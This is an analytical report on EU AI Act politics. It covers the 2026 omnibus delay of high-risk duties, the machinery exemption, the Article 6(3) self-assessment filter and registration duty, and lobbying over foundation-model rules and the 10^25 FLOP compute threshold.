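In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, published papers asking the EU to change the Act. On 3 July more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, sent the Commission an open letter asking it to "stop the clock". They wanted a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled this out the next day.

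On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a pause after all, but a shorter one that excluded general-purpose models. It had consulted the public for four weeks that autumn. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that several business representatives asked for later dates, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for them. Small firms asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

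The Commission estimated that its amendments to the Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, with €68 million to €204 million of savings coming from the later dates. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". An assessment would normally have weighed those savings against the effects on the people the duties protect.

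The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed later that month. They had to finish before 2 August, when the first high-risk duties were due to start. A session on 28 April ended without agreement, but the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said she was "very confident" about the next one, as Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament and the Council approved it in June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

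### Twelve sectors or one

The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working document that negotiators prepared the day after the deal, puts each institution's text next to the agreed one. These are the main differences on delay and products:

| Issue | Commission proposal | Parliament | Council | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
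| Start of duties for high-risk AI in products | Twelve months after the same confirmation; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Product sectors moved to Section B | None | All twelve | None | Machinery only |
| Overlap between the Act and product laws | No new power | Dealt with by the move to Section B | Guidance | Guidance, plus a power to limit overlapping duties |
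| High-risk systems already on the market | Exempt until their design changes significantly | Same | Same | Same |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |

The issue in the third row nearly prevented the deal. Section A covered twelve kinds of product, including machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Parliament wanted to delete the section and move everything in it to Section B.

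Under Parliament's text, the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight would still have applied, as essential safety requirements under each of the twelve product laws. The Commission could have added detailed rules, but these could not have gone beyond the Act, and it would have had no deadline for adopting them.

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, argues that this would have produced inconsistent rules across sectors, overloaded standards bodies and left whole industries in legal limbo. Caroli worked on the original Act as an adviser in Parliament and is a critic of the exemption. The limbo might have been less complete than Caroli suggests, because Parliament's wording gave the requirements some legal force before the Commission had written anything. But lift inspectors would have had to apply general AI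 requirements with little guidance on what they meant for lifts. Parliament's text also left out quality management, post-sale monitoring and serious-incident reporting, all of which the final deal requires for machinery.

In 2023, Parliament had generally wanted stricter rules than the governments did, but now it was pressing for exemptions and most governments were resisting. The 2024 elections had moved Parliament to the right, and its left wing put much of its effort into a new ban on "nudifier" tools. According to Caroli, the left was counting on the Commission and the governments to block the product exemption. Parliament was still stricter on marking AI-generated content, for which it wanted the shortest grace period.

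### The case for the exemption

The industry's main complaint was double regulation. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (March 2026) said that many companies already under strict product laws now faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation". The complaint has some merit. If two laws regulate the same emergency stop but use different definitions or standards, the manufacturer has to pay to deal with the differences, which doesn't make anyone safer.

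The cost of double assessment is harder to establish. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement issued on the day of the deal, said that ending it would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The Commission's original impact assessment had put the maximum cost of complying with the Act at €10,000 for companies, Niestadt reports, although the Commission has since conceded that several of its estimates may have been too low. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but a sixtyfold gap is still a reason not to put much trust in either.

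The Act already contained other ways to avoid duplicate work. The European Parliament and Council point out in the omnibus that companies can add AI risks to their existing risk assessment and quality management system. The maker of an AI-controlled press could therefore have done one risk assessment with a section on AI. Parliament and the Council say only that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps", which is a modest reason to remove a whole sector from the Act's direct reach.

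### What machinery makers must still do

Most machines containing AI were never high-risk under the Act. As with cars, AI in machinery normally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. A system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close might qualify, but one that predicts when a bearing will wear out would not.

For systems that qualify, the move to Section B removes the Act's technical obligations, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The manufacturer must still comply with the Machinery Regulation, the EU's general law on machine safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to keep assessing risks based on current technical standards, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

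The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent with" the Act. Until there are AI standards for machinery, authorities will presume that a product meets the new requirements if its manufacturer follows the standards written for the Act.

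On paper, this arrangement is much firmer than the one for cars. If the Commission meets its obligations, a machine sold in late 2028 should be about as safe as it would have been under the Act.

One weakness is that the omnibus does not make the new machinery requirements apply automatically if the Commission is late. Machinery makers would carry on under the existing machinery rules, whereas lifts and toys, which stayed in Section A, come under the Act in August 2028 regardless of what the Commission does. Parliament or the Council can also object to the Commission's text, which would cause further delay.

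The other weakness is that the list of rules the Commission has to carry over leaves out the duties of companies that use the machines. The Act requires anyone using a high-risk system to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. Employers must also tell workers before they use such a system on them. Workplace safety law has its own rules on training and informing staff, so factory workers still have some protection, but they lose rules written specifically for AI.

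### A second route for the other eleven

The sectors that stayed in Section A may also get some relief. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific duties in the Act where a product law already gives equivalent or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to say which systems and duties this covers.

For example, EU law already requires makers of medical devices to run a quality management system, so the Commission could decide that the device rules are good enough and exempt those makers from the AI Act's version of the requirement. It could exempt them from the Act's rules on training data only if device law contained equivalent rules.

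This power is more precise than moving a whole sector, and if the Commission applies the conditions strictly, it should remove only real duplication. But "equivalent" is open to interpretation, and the companies that failed to get their sector moved in May now have a reason to lobby the Commission over individual duties. None of the three institutions had asked for this power before the talks. In the negotiators' working document, the passage explaining it appears only in the column for the final agreement, so the public had no draft to comment on. Parliament and the Council each have three months to block whatever the Commission adopts, and can extend that by another three.

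### Who changed the governments' minds?

Industrial companies campaigned openly for relief. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch told Bloomberg that the company would redirect planned AI investment if the Act did not change, according to the German newspaper junge Welt. In PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the German machinery association VDMA called the omnibus the last chance to avert double regulation of AI in machinery and welcomed German chancellor Friedrich Merz's support.

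At the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, Merz had promised to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation". He had little success at first. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI on 23 April. The session five days later failed over the same issue.

The Council then changed its position in about a week. Caroli reports that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, disregarding the Social Democrats in his coalition. France and Italy came to support Germany, and the Commission began to soften its firm opposition to Parliament's plan. The heads of seven companies, including Siemens, ASML, Airbus and SAP, published an open letter warning of deindustrialisation. The letter came out just before the governments' ambassadors met on 6 May to set a new negotiating mandate,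 according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*, and the deal was reached that night.

This is better evidence of influence than anything in the case of cars, because governments that had refused any concession on 23 April accepted one two weeks later. Neither the safety of machines nor the overlap between the two laws had changed in that time, so the explanation has to be political.

The August deadline offers another political explanation besides lobbying. Without a deal by then, the high-risk duties would have started before the standards were ready, which hardly anyone wanted. Parliament could therefore wait for concessions, and the governments might have conceded one sector to secure the delay even if Siemens had not lobbied. Machinery was the obvious candidate. Early in 2026 ten governments, including those of Germany, France and Italy, had asked the EU to clarify how the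 Act overlapped with machinery law, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. France and Italy moved late, but given that earlier request, their change of position was small.

The evidence falls just short of showing that industry lobbying produced the machinery exemption. A news report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* says that legislators excluded machinery "following calls from businesses" such as Siemens and ASML, which establishes the order of events but not the cause. Caroli's account goes further, but Caroli is an outside analyst and hedges some claims, such as that Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was "allegedly" taking cues from Berlin. A record of Merz's conversations with Paris and Rome would be much stronger evidence. Most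 plausibly, Merz's intervention, which industry had encouraged, led to the exemption, and other governments' reluctance limited it to a single sector.

Much of the industry was disappointed. Negotiators had considered exempting medical devices and toys as well, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*, but did not exempt either. DIGITALEUROPE complained that medical technology companies, 95 percent of them small or medium-sized by its count, still faced overlapping rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, called the deal a "missed opportunity", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Medical devices may still leave Section A through changes to the device laws themselves. Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors has warned that such changes could make the Act's high-risk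 safeguards inapplicable.

### Was the delay justified?

The machinery exemption got most of the attention in the talks, but the delay affects far more systems. The duties now start 16 months later for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and a year later for high-risk AI in products.

The argument for postponing them is good. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into something an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. By late 2025 those standards were behind schedule, and many governments had not yet set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on. A small company would have had to guess how accurate its system had to be, and could have been fined for guessing wrong. Even Caroli, who criticizes the product exemption, writes that the original timetable was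 widely considered unworkable for industry.

This justifies a delay, but not necessarily one of this length. The Commission had wanted the duties to start soon after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both were concerned that nobody would know in advance when the rules would take effect. That concern is fair, but the duties will now wait until December 2027 even if the standards are finished a year earlier.

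CCIA had asked for exactly these fixed dates. The match is weak evidence of influence, because both dates were already in the Commission's proposal and certainty benefits authorities as well as companies. Business groups also disagreed with each other. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on the standards, while telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. Signatories of the "stop the clock" letter got a pause of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems instead of two years, and none for general-purpose models.

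The more serious objection is that some systems will permanently escape the duties. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the starting date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act already contained this rule, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin. The omnibus also clarifies that selling one unit before the starting date is enough for this rule to cover every later unit of the same type and model.

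A company that starts selling applicant-ranking software in November 2027 can still sell the same software to other employers in 2032 without ever meeting the Act's requirements on training data or human oversight, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to meet all of them.

Many systems will lose this protection because companies often update software such as hiring tools. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave a flawed system alone, since a major improvement could make the full set of duties apply. There is a case for not making companies redesign products that were legal when they launched, but the lack of standards justifies only giving them more time. Legislators required even unchanged systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, and they could have set a deadline for private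 employers and banks too.

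## The filter for high-risk uses and the duty to register

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in hiring, education and credit, but some of these systems will never have to meet them. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a company can conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and treat it as exempt. This filter was not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The company must still register each exempted system in an EU database, a duty that the Commission tried to abolish in 2025.

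### From a fixed list to self-assessment

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and essential services such as credit. In the 2021 draft, as Corporate Europe Observatory explains, any system on the list was automatically high-risk. That made the rule easy to apply, but the rule also covered some fairly harmless software. The employment entry, for example, included AI for "advertising vacancies" alongside AI for screening applicants.

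In the adopted Act, a listed use creates only a presumption. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) can rebut it if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The exemption is open to a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
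- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the style of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. A program that checks whether a teacher marked some essays unusually harshly could qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents that an official will then read.

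A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion. The provider must write down its assessment before it sells the system, and hand it over if a national authority asks. An authority that disagrees can make the provider comply with the high-risk duties, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The Commission must publish guidelines with examples, and it can add, change or remove conditions through delegated acts.

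### Two hiring tools

Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts job advertisements. A recruiter types in the duties and the salary, then edits the text before publishing it. Legislators changed "advertising vacancies" in the list of high-risk uses to placing "targeted job advertisements", so the list may not cover the tool. But the entry still covers AI for recruitment in general, so a cautious provider would apply the filter anyway.

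The tool does not profile anyone, because it processes information about a job, not a person. If it polishes an advertisement the recruiter has already written, it clearly meets the second condition. If it writes the first draft, the provider would have to argue that drafting is a narrow procedural task or preparatory work, which is less certain. The wording of an advertisement can put off women or older people, but the recruiter can correct that before publication. The provider could reasonably conclude that the tool is exempt, unless the tool also used personal data to choose who sees each advertisement.

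A second tool reads 400 applications and ranks the applicants. It can't be exempted as preparatory because it uses personal data to predict how well people would do the job, which is profiling. Even without the profiling rule, its provider would have a weak argument that ranking is only preparatory because a recruiter makes the final choice. If the recruiter interviews only the top ten, the tool has rejected the other 390.

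A tool that summarises each application in five lines is a harder case. It gives no score, and its provider could call the summaries preparatory. But what a summary includes can determine who gets an interview, and a remark that someone "changes jobs frequently" is close to an evaluation. Two providers could in good faith disagree about whether nearly identical products are exempt, and both would save money by claiming the exemption.

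### What companies asked for

In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a white paper on the Act, much of it about general-purpose models. In it, the company said it would not support using its language model GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest text for job postings if a person reviewed the text before publication. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that the company asked legislators not to classify as high-risk either drafting job descriptions or drafting exam questions for a person to choose from.

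OpenAI's request was sensible, because a bad job description does much less harm than a program that wrongly rejects applicants. Article 6(3) now separates high-risk uses from other uses roughly where OpenAI suggested.

Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the paper at Time magazine's request. He said that an exemption added after OpenAI raised its concerns "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". He said the exemption covered systems that have no material impact on human decisions or merely assist in making them.

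That makes the exemption a matched outcome. Leufer, an outside critic of OpenAI, compared the company's request with the text and did not claim to know why legislators had changed it. He made the comment in June 2023, before the trilogue produced the four conditions, so it concerns an earlier version of the exemption. Perrigo quotes a Commission source on a meeting with OpenAI three months before the paper, but he quotes nobody who says the paper changed the law.

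Other companies besides OpenAI also raised concerns about the high-risk categories. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Uber's complaint that the draft classified all AI in employment as high-risk "instead of a case-by-case assessment". Snap, the maker of Snapchat, objected to the entry on biometric categorisation, and Spotify was concerned about the high-risk categories in general. The carmakers' association and its co-signatories also asked for a narrower list in their joint statement of February 2023.

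Uber got its case-by-case assessment, but the profiling rule limits how the company can use it. Software that assigns work to drivers or rates them based on their past behaviour probably counts as profiling, which would make it high-risk whatever Uber concludes.

Some of the other evidence is less relevant to the filter than it first appears. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, an earlier report for Corporate Europe Observatory, Schyns (2023) writes that Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. This seems to refer to companies checking their own compliance, which the 2021 draft already allowed for most listed uses. Deciding whether the duties apply at all is a much bigger power. Google's worry that legislators would add "too many new criteria for the risk assessment" was about proposed rules for general-purpose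 AI. The positions of BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE in the same report also concern general-purpose AI.

Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act let providers opt out of the high-risk duties if they notified the authorities. Microsoft supported the opt-out but opposed the notification because it thought the authorities lacked the resources to deal with the notices. It wanted companies to assess their systems internally and show the assessment to an authority on request. The adopted Act dropped the individual notice, as Microsoft wanted, but added a duty to register.

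### Objections to the filter

In September 2023, 118 organisations called on legislators to remove the filter. They blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" in a statement published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as Aszódi (2023), *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They mainly objected that a company would decide for itself whether the law applied to it. In the version from Amnesty International (2023), they also predicted fragmentation within the EU and uncertainty about which systems were high-risk. Both Parliament and the Council had put a version of the filter in their drafts, so the organisations asked for a return to the Commission's original rule.

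Parliament's Legal Service raised a similar concern on 13 October 2023, when it commented on a compromise in which the Commission had proposed three conditions for exemption. It wrote that the proposal left companies "wide room" to decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and that it seemed to conflict with the general aim of the Act.

News reports and campaigners called this document a legal opinion. But when a member of the public requested a copy, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion, only an informal "non-paper", which Parliament then published (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*). The paper's informal status does not weaken its criticism, but it let negotiators set the criticism aside more easily, and they did so within weeks. The leading members of Parliament revised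 the text but kept the filter, according to a Euractiv report, *Leading MEPs revise high-risk classification, ignoring negative legal opinion* (2023), and negotiators agreed on it in principle in late October.

The argument for the filter is that many systems in the listed areas carry little risk, so applying every duty to all of them would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone. Schyns cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of all AI would have been high-risk under the Commission's draft. The job-advertisement tool shows that some narrowing was justified.

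Legislators could instead have narrowed the high-risk category themselves by exempting harmless uses by name, as they partly did when they reworded the entry on job advertisements. A list of exempt uses would have been more predictable and left less to the provider's judgement, but it would have gone out of date quickly. Chatbots that summarise applications were hardly a consideration when the Commission wrote its draft in 2021. Self-assessment works better for new products, provided somebody checks the results.

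### The duty to register

Article 49(2) makes such checks easier. Before selling an exempted system, the provider must enter it in an EU database. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. The provider does not have to tell anyone else about its decision, so without the database an authority might not know there was an assessment to ask for. The public entries also let competitors, journalists and rejected job applicants see which systems providers claim are exempt, and anyone who thinks a claim is wrong can complain to an authority.

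In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the duty to register as part of the omnibus. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to an authority on request. Microsoft had wanted almost exactly this in 2023, but the proposal came two years later and no record connects the two, so the similarity doesn't show that Microsoft influenced the proposal.

In slides for the Council, the European Commission called the registration burden "not justified for AI systems that are not high-risk". This argument depends on providers always classifying their systems correctly, and the database exists because some may not.

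The savings from changing the registration duty also appear to have been tiny. Of the €429.5 million a year that the Commission hoped to save with its amendments, up to €429.25 million would come from weaker rules on staff training in AI, later start dates and relief for mid-sized companies, according to the figures Niestadt lists. If the total is the sum of its parts, registration and all the other changes together would save about €250,000 a year across the whole EU.

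In Niestadt's survey of industry views, the supporters of removal are two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA. The opponents were more numerous:

| Who objected | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| The EU's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion | Keep registration |
| BEUC, the European consumer organisation | Keep registration |
| Standing Committee of European Doctors | Restore registration |
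| Civil society groups, in a letter of February 2026 | Restore registration |
| European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body | Require providers to register exempted systems or notify authorities where necessary |

A Council draft dated 23 January 2026 restored the duty to register, two days after the data protection authorities adopted their opinion, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council confirmed this in its position of 13 March. Five days later, two committees of Parliament also voted for a simplified version, by 101 votes to 9. Parliament and the Council had therefore agreed on registration before their negotiations began, and the May deal brought it back, as IAPP reported.

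Campaigners' influence needs the same scrutiny as that of companies. The February letter came too late to influence the Council's January draft, although it may have helped in Parliament. The data protection authorities' opinion came only two days before the draft, and governments may already have made up their minds. Registration probably survived in large part because removing it would have saved so little. Most of the industry had more valuable things to ask for, such as the delay, and national authorities had their own reason to want the database, since they will have to find the misclassified systems.

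In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shorten the form. They deleted two of its nine items: the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available. An entry must still name the provider and the system, describe its purpose and state which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

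The loss of the summary matters more, because the provider of the five-line summaries can now enter "preparatory task" without publicly explaining why its product does not evaluate applicants. A rejected applicant cannot demand the full assessment, although an authority still can. The provider saves very little, because it has to write down its reasons for the internal assessment anyway. Without the list of countries, an authority in Portugal also has to find out for itself whether a system in the database is on sale there.

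## Foundation models and the EU compute threshold

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but a model like GPT-4 can rank applicants, draft contracts or write computer code, and its developer may never learn how a customer uses it. In 2023 legislators called such models foundation models, and the Act now calls them general-purpose AI models. One of the most heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations was whether their developers should have duties of their own.

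### From no duties to duties for every model

In its April 2021 draft, the Commission placed the safety duties on the company that turned a model into a product. It mentioned suppliers of pre-trained models only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, where it asked them to cooperate with those companies "as appropriate". According to the legal analysis *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for a single task, such as classifying images.

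The Council's approach then changed with its presidency, which rotates among member governments every six months. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI from the Act. The French presidency reversed this in the first half of 2022 and extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept that idea but left the details to the Commission, which avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging. The Council adopted this version on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A developer could still avoid the duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms of use.

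Parliament was slower, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The objection had some merit, since a chatbot that writes poems would have had the same duties as software that screens job applicants.

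The version that Parliament adopted on 14 June dropped the proposal and created separate duties for all foundation models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to prevent illegal output, disclose that the content came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data.

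Corporate Europe Observatory reports that researchers at Stanford University compared existing models with Parliament's requirements and found that most developers did not meet them. The developers disclosed especially little about copyrighted data and energy use.

### What the large developers asked for

OpenAI began lobbying on this point before it released ChatGPT. Three of its employees first met Commission officials in June 2022, and the Commission recorded that they were "concerned that general purpose AI systems would be included as high-risk ...". A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI seemed afraid of overregulation but did not explain what good regulation would look like.

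In a September 2022 white paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Almost any fluent paragraph fits that description, so the objection was reasonable. OpenAI thought the Act's separate duty to label AI content was enough.

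Parliament's June 2023 version did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for", Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo after reading the paper. The outcome matched OpenAI's request, but there is little evidence that OpenAI caused it. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument to officials, and Voss's objection shows that part of Parliament opposed the high-risk label anyway. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments, and that it supported the separate category for foundation models.

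In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He then withdrew the threat.

Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, said that Microsoft's ethics team had pushed for voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones.

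After Parliament's vote, the companies turned to the Commission and the member governments. In papers that the Swedish government later released, Microsoft asked legislators to remove the references to independent experts. The United States government had suggested in August 2023 that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Microsoft also wanted developers to report on energy efficiency but not on their wider environmental impact.

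By October 2023 negotiators were discussing tiered rules, with the strictest duties for "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft urged governments to regulate "only" the most capable category of models. The public did not learn of the tiers until 17 October, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks.

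If that is right, the negotiators must already have been discussing the tiers, so the paper is good evidence of privileged access but poor evidence that Microsoft invented them. Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, comparing the plan to regulating how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing it.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

In the final months, the most influential lobbying seems to have come from two much smaller companies, Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which were both developing large language models. Mistral was founded in Paris in spring 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Both companies could tell their governments that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American models, an argument Google could hardly make.

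Mistral's adviser Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. In office, he said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. As a Mistral adviser and shareholder, he argued that Parliament's text effectively prohibited European language models. Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

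With René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, O also initiated an open letter that 150 European companies signed in the summer of 2023. The signatories warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop or use foundation models. Many of them were potential customers for these models, so their interests differed somewhat from Mistral's. A company that builds products on someone else's model may benefit if the developer has to test that model first.

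Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government. The group says O played an outsized role in shaping France's position but cites no record of what he told ministers. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI with people from Google and Meta. Mistral also attended the dinner with President Macron after which Stanislas Polu of Dust described how quickly his advice had become an announcement.

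Lobbying in Germany is better documented. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI but not the models, and the German government later argued the same.

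That sequence suggests influence, but the government also had its own reasons. In April 2023, before any of those 12 meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage. OpenAI had made Aleph Alpha's argument in 2022, and Microsoft had made it in March 2023. The argument also follows fairly naturally from the Commission's original plan to regulate AI by use. The 12 meetings probably strengthened a position that German officials already found attractive.

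In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. The next month, the three governments asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the request, and for a few weeks it was unclear whether the Act would pass before the 2024 elections.

### The two tiers

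Negotiators settled the question within the first 22 hours of their last session in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and provide necessary information to companies that build on their models. Developers must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their models' training content. Open-source models below the compute threshold are exempt from some of these duties.

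Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the models misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The table compares this result with Parliament's text.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | All foundation models | Systemic-risk models only |
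| Involve independent experts | All foundation models | Not required |
| Ensure cybersecurity | All foundation models | Systemic-risk models only |
| Prevent illegal output | Generative models | No general duty |
| Summarise training data | Generative models, for copyrighted material | All models, for all training content |
| Environment | Reduce risks to the environment | Document energy consumption |
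| Report serious incidents | Not included | Systemic-risk models only |

The final law matches Microsoft's requests on independent experts and energy. Google and Microsoft lost on training data, where they had asked legislators to delete a duty and the final law contains a broader one. The music, publishing and film industries also lobby, so the broader duty may have been a success for them.

### How the threshold works

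Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Press reports sometimes describe the threshold as a computing speed, but a slow computer that runs for long enough can reach it too. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

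Two examples, which correspond roughly to models that Meta released in 2024, fall on either side of the threshold:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.
- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it.

The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens. A company with enough text can therefore reach 10^25 FLOP with a model of modest size.

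A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. Developers can give this notice before training starts because they have to reserve the computers in advance.

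A developer can challenge the presumption by trying to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. For example, a model counts as having wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

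Legislators chose compute because it is easy to measure early. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, and even then people disagree about which tests to use. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

### Why 10^25?

During the trilogue, negotiators considered values from 10^21 to 10^26. The number of operations at the top of that range is 100,000 times the number at the bottom, and a cost estimate gives an idea of what this means. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that a developer rents Nvidia's H100 chips for $2 an hour and uses 40 percent of their capacity:

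- At 40 percent, one chip performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour.
- Reaching 10^25 operations therefore takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, which cost $6.9 million.
- Allowing half as much again for bugs and failed runs brings the total to about $10 million.

By the same method, before allowing for failures, 10^21 operations would cost about $700 and 10^26 about $69 million. A threshold at the bottom of the range would have covered student projects, while one at the top might have covered nobody in 2023.

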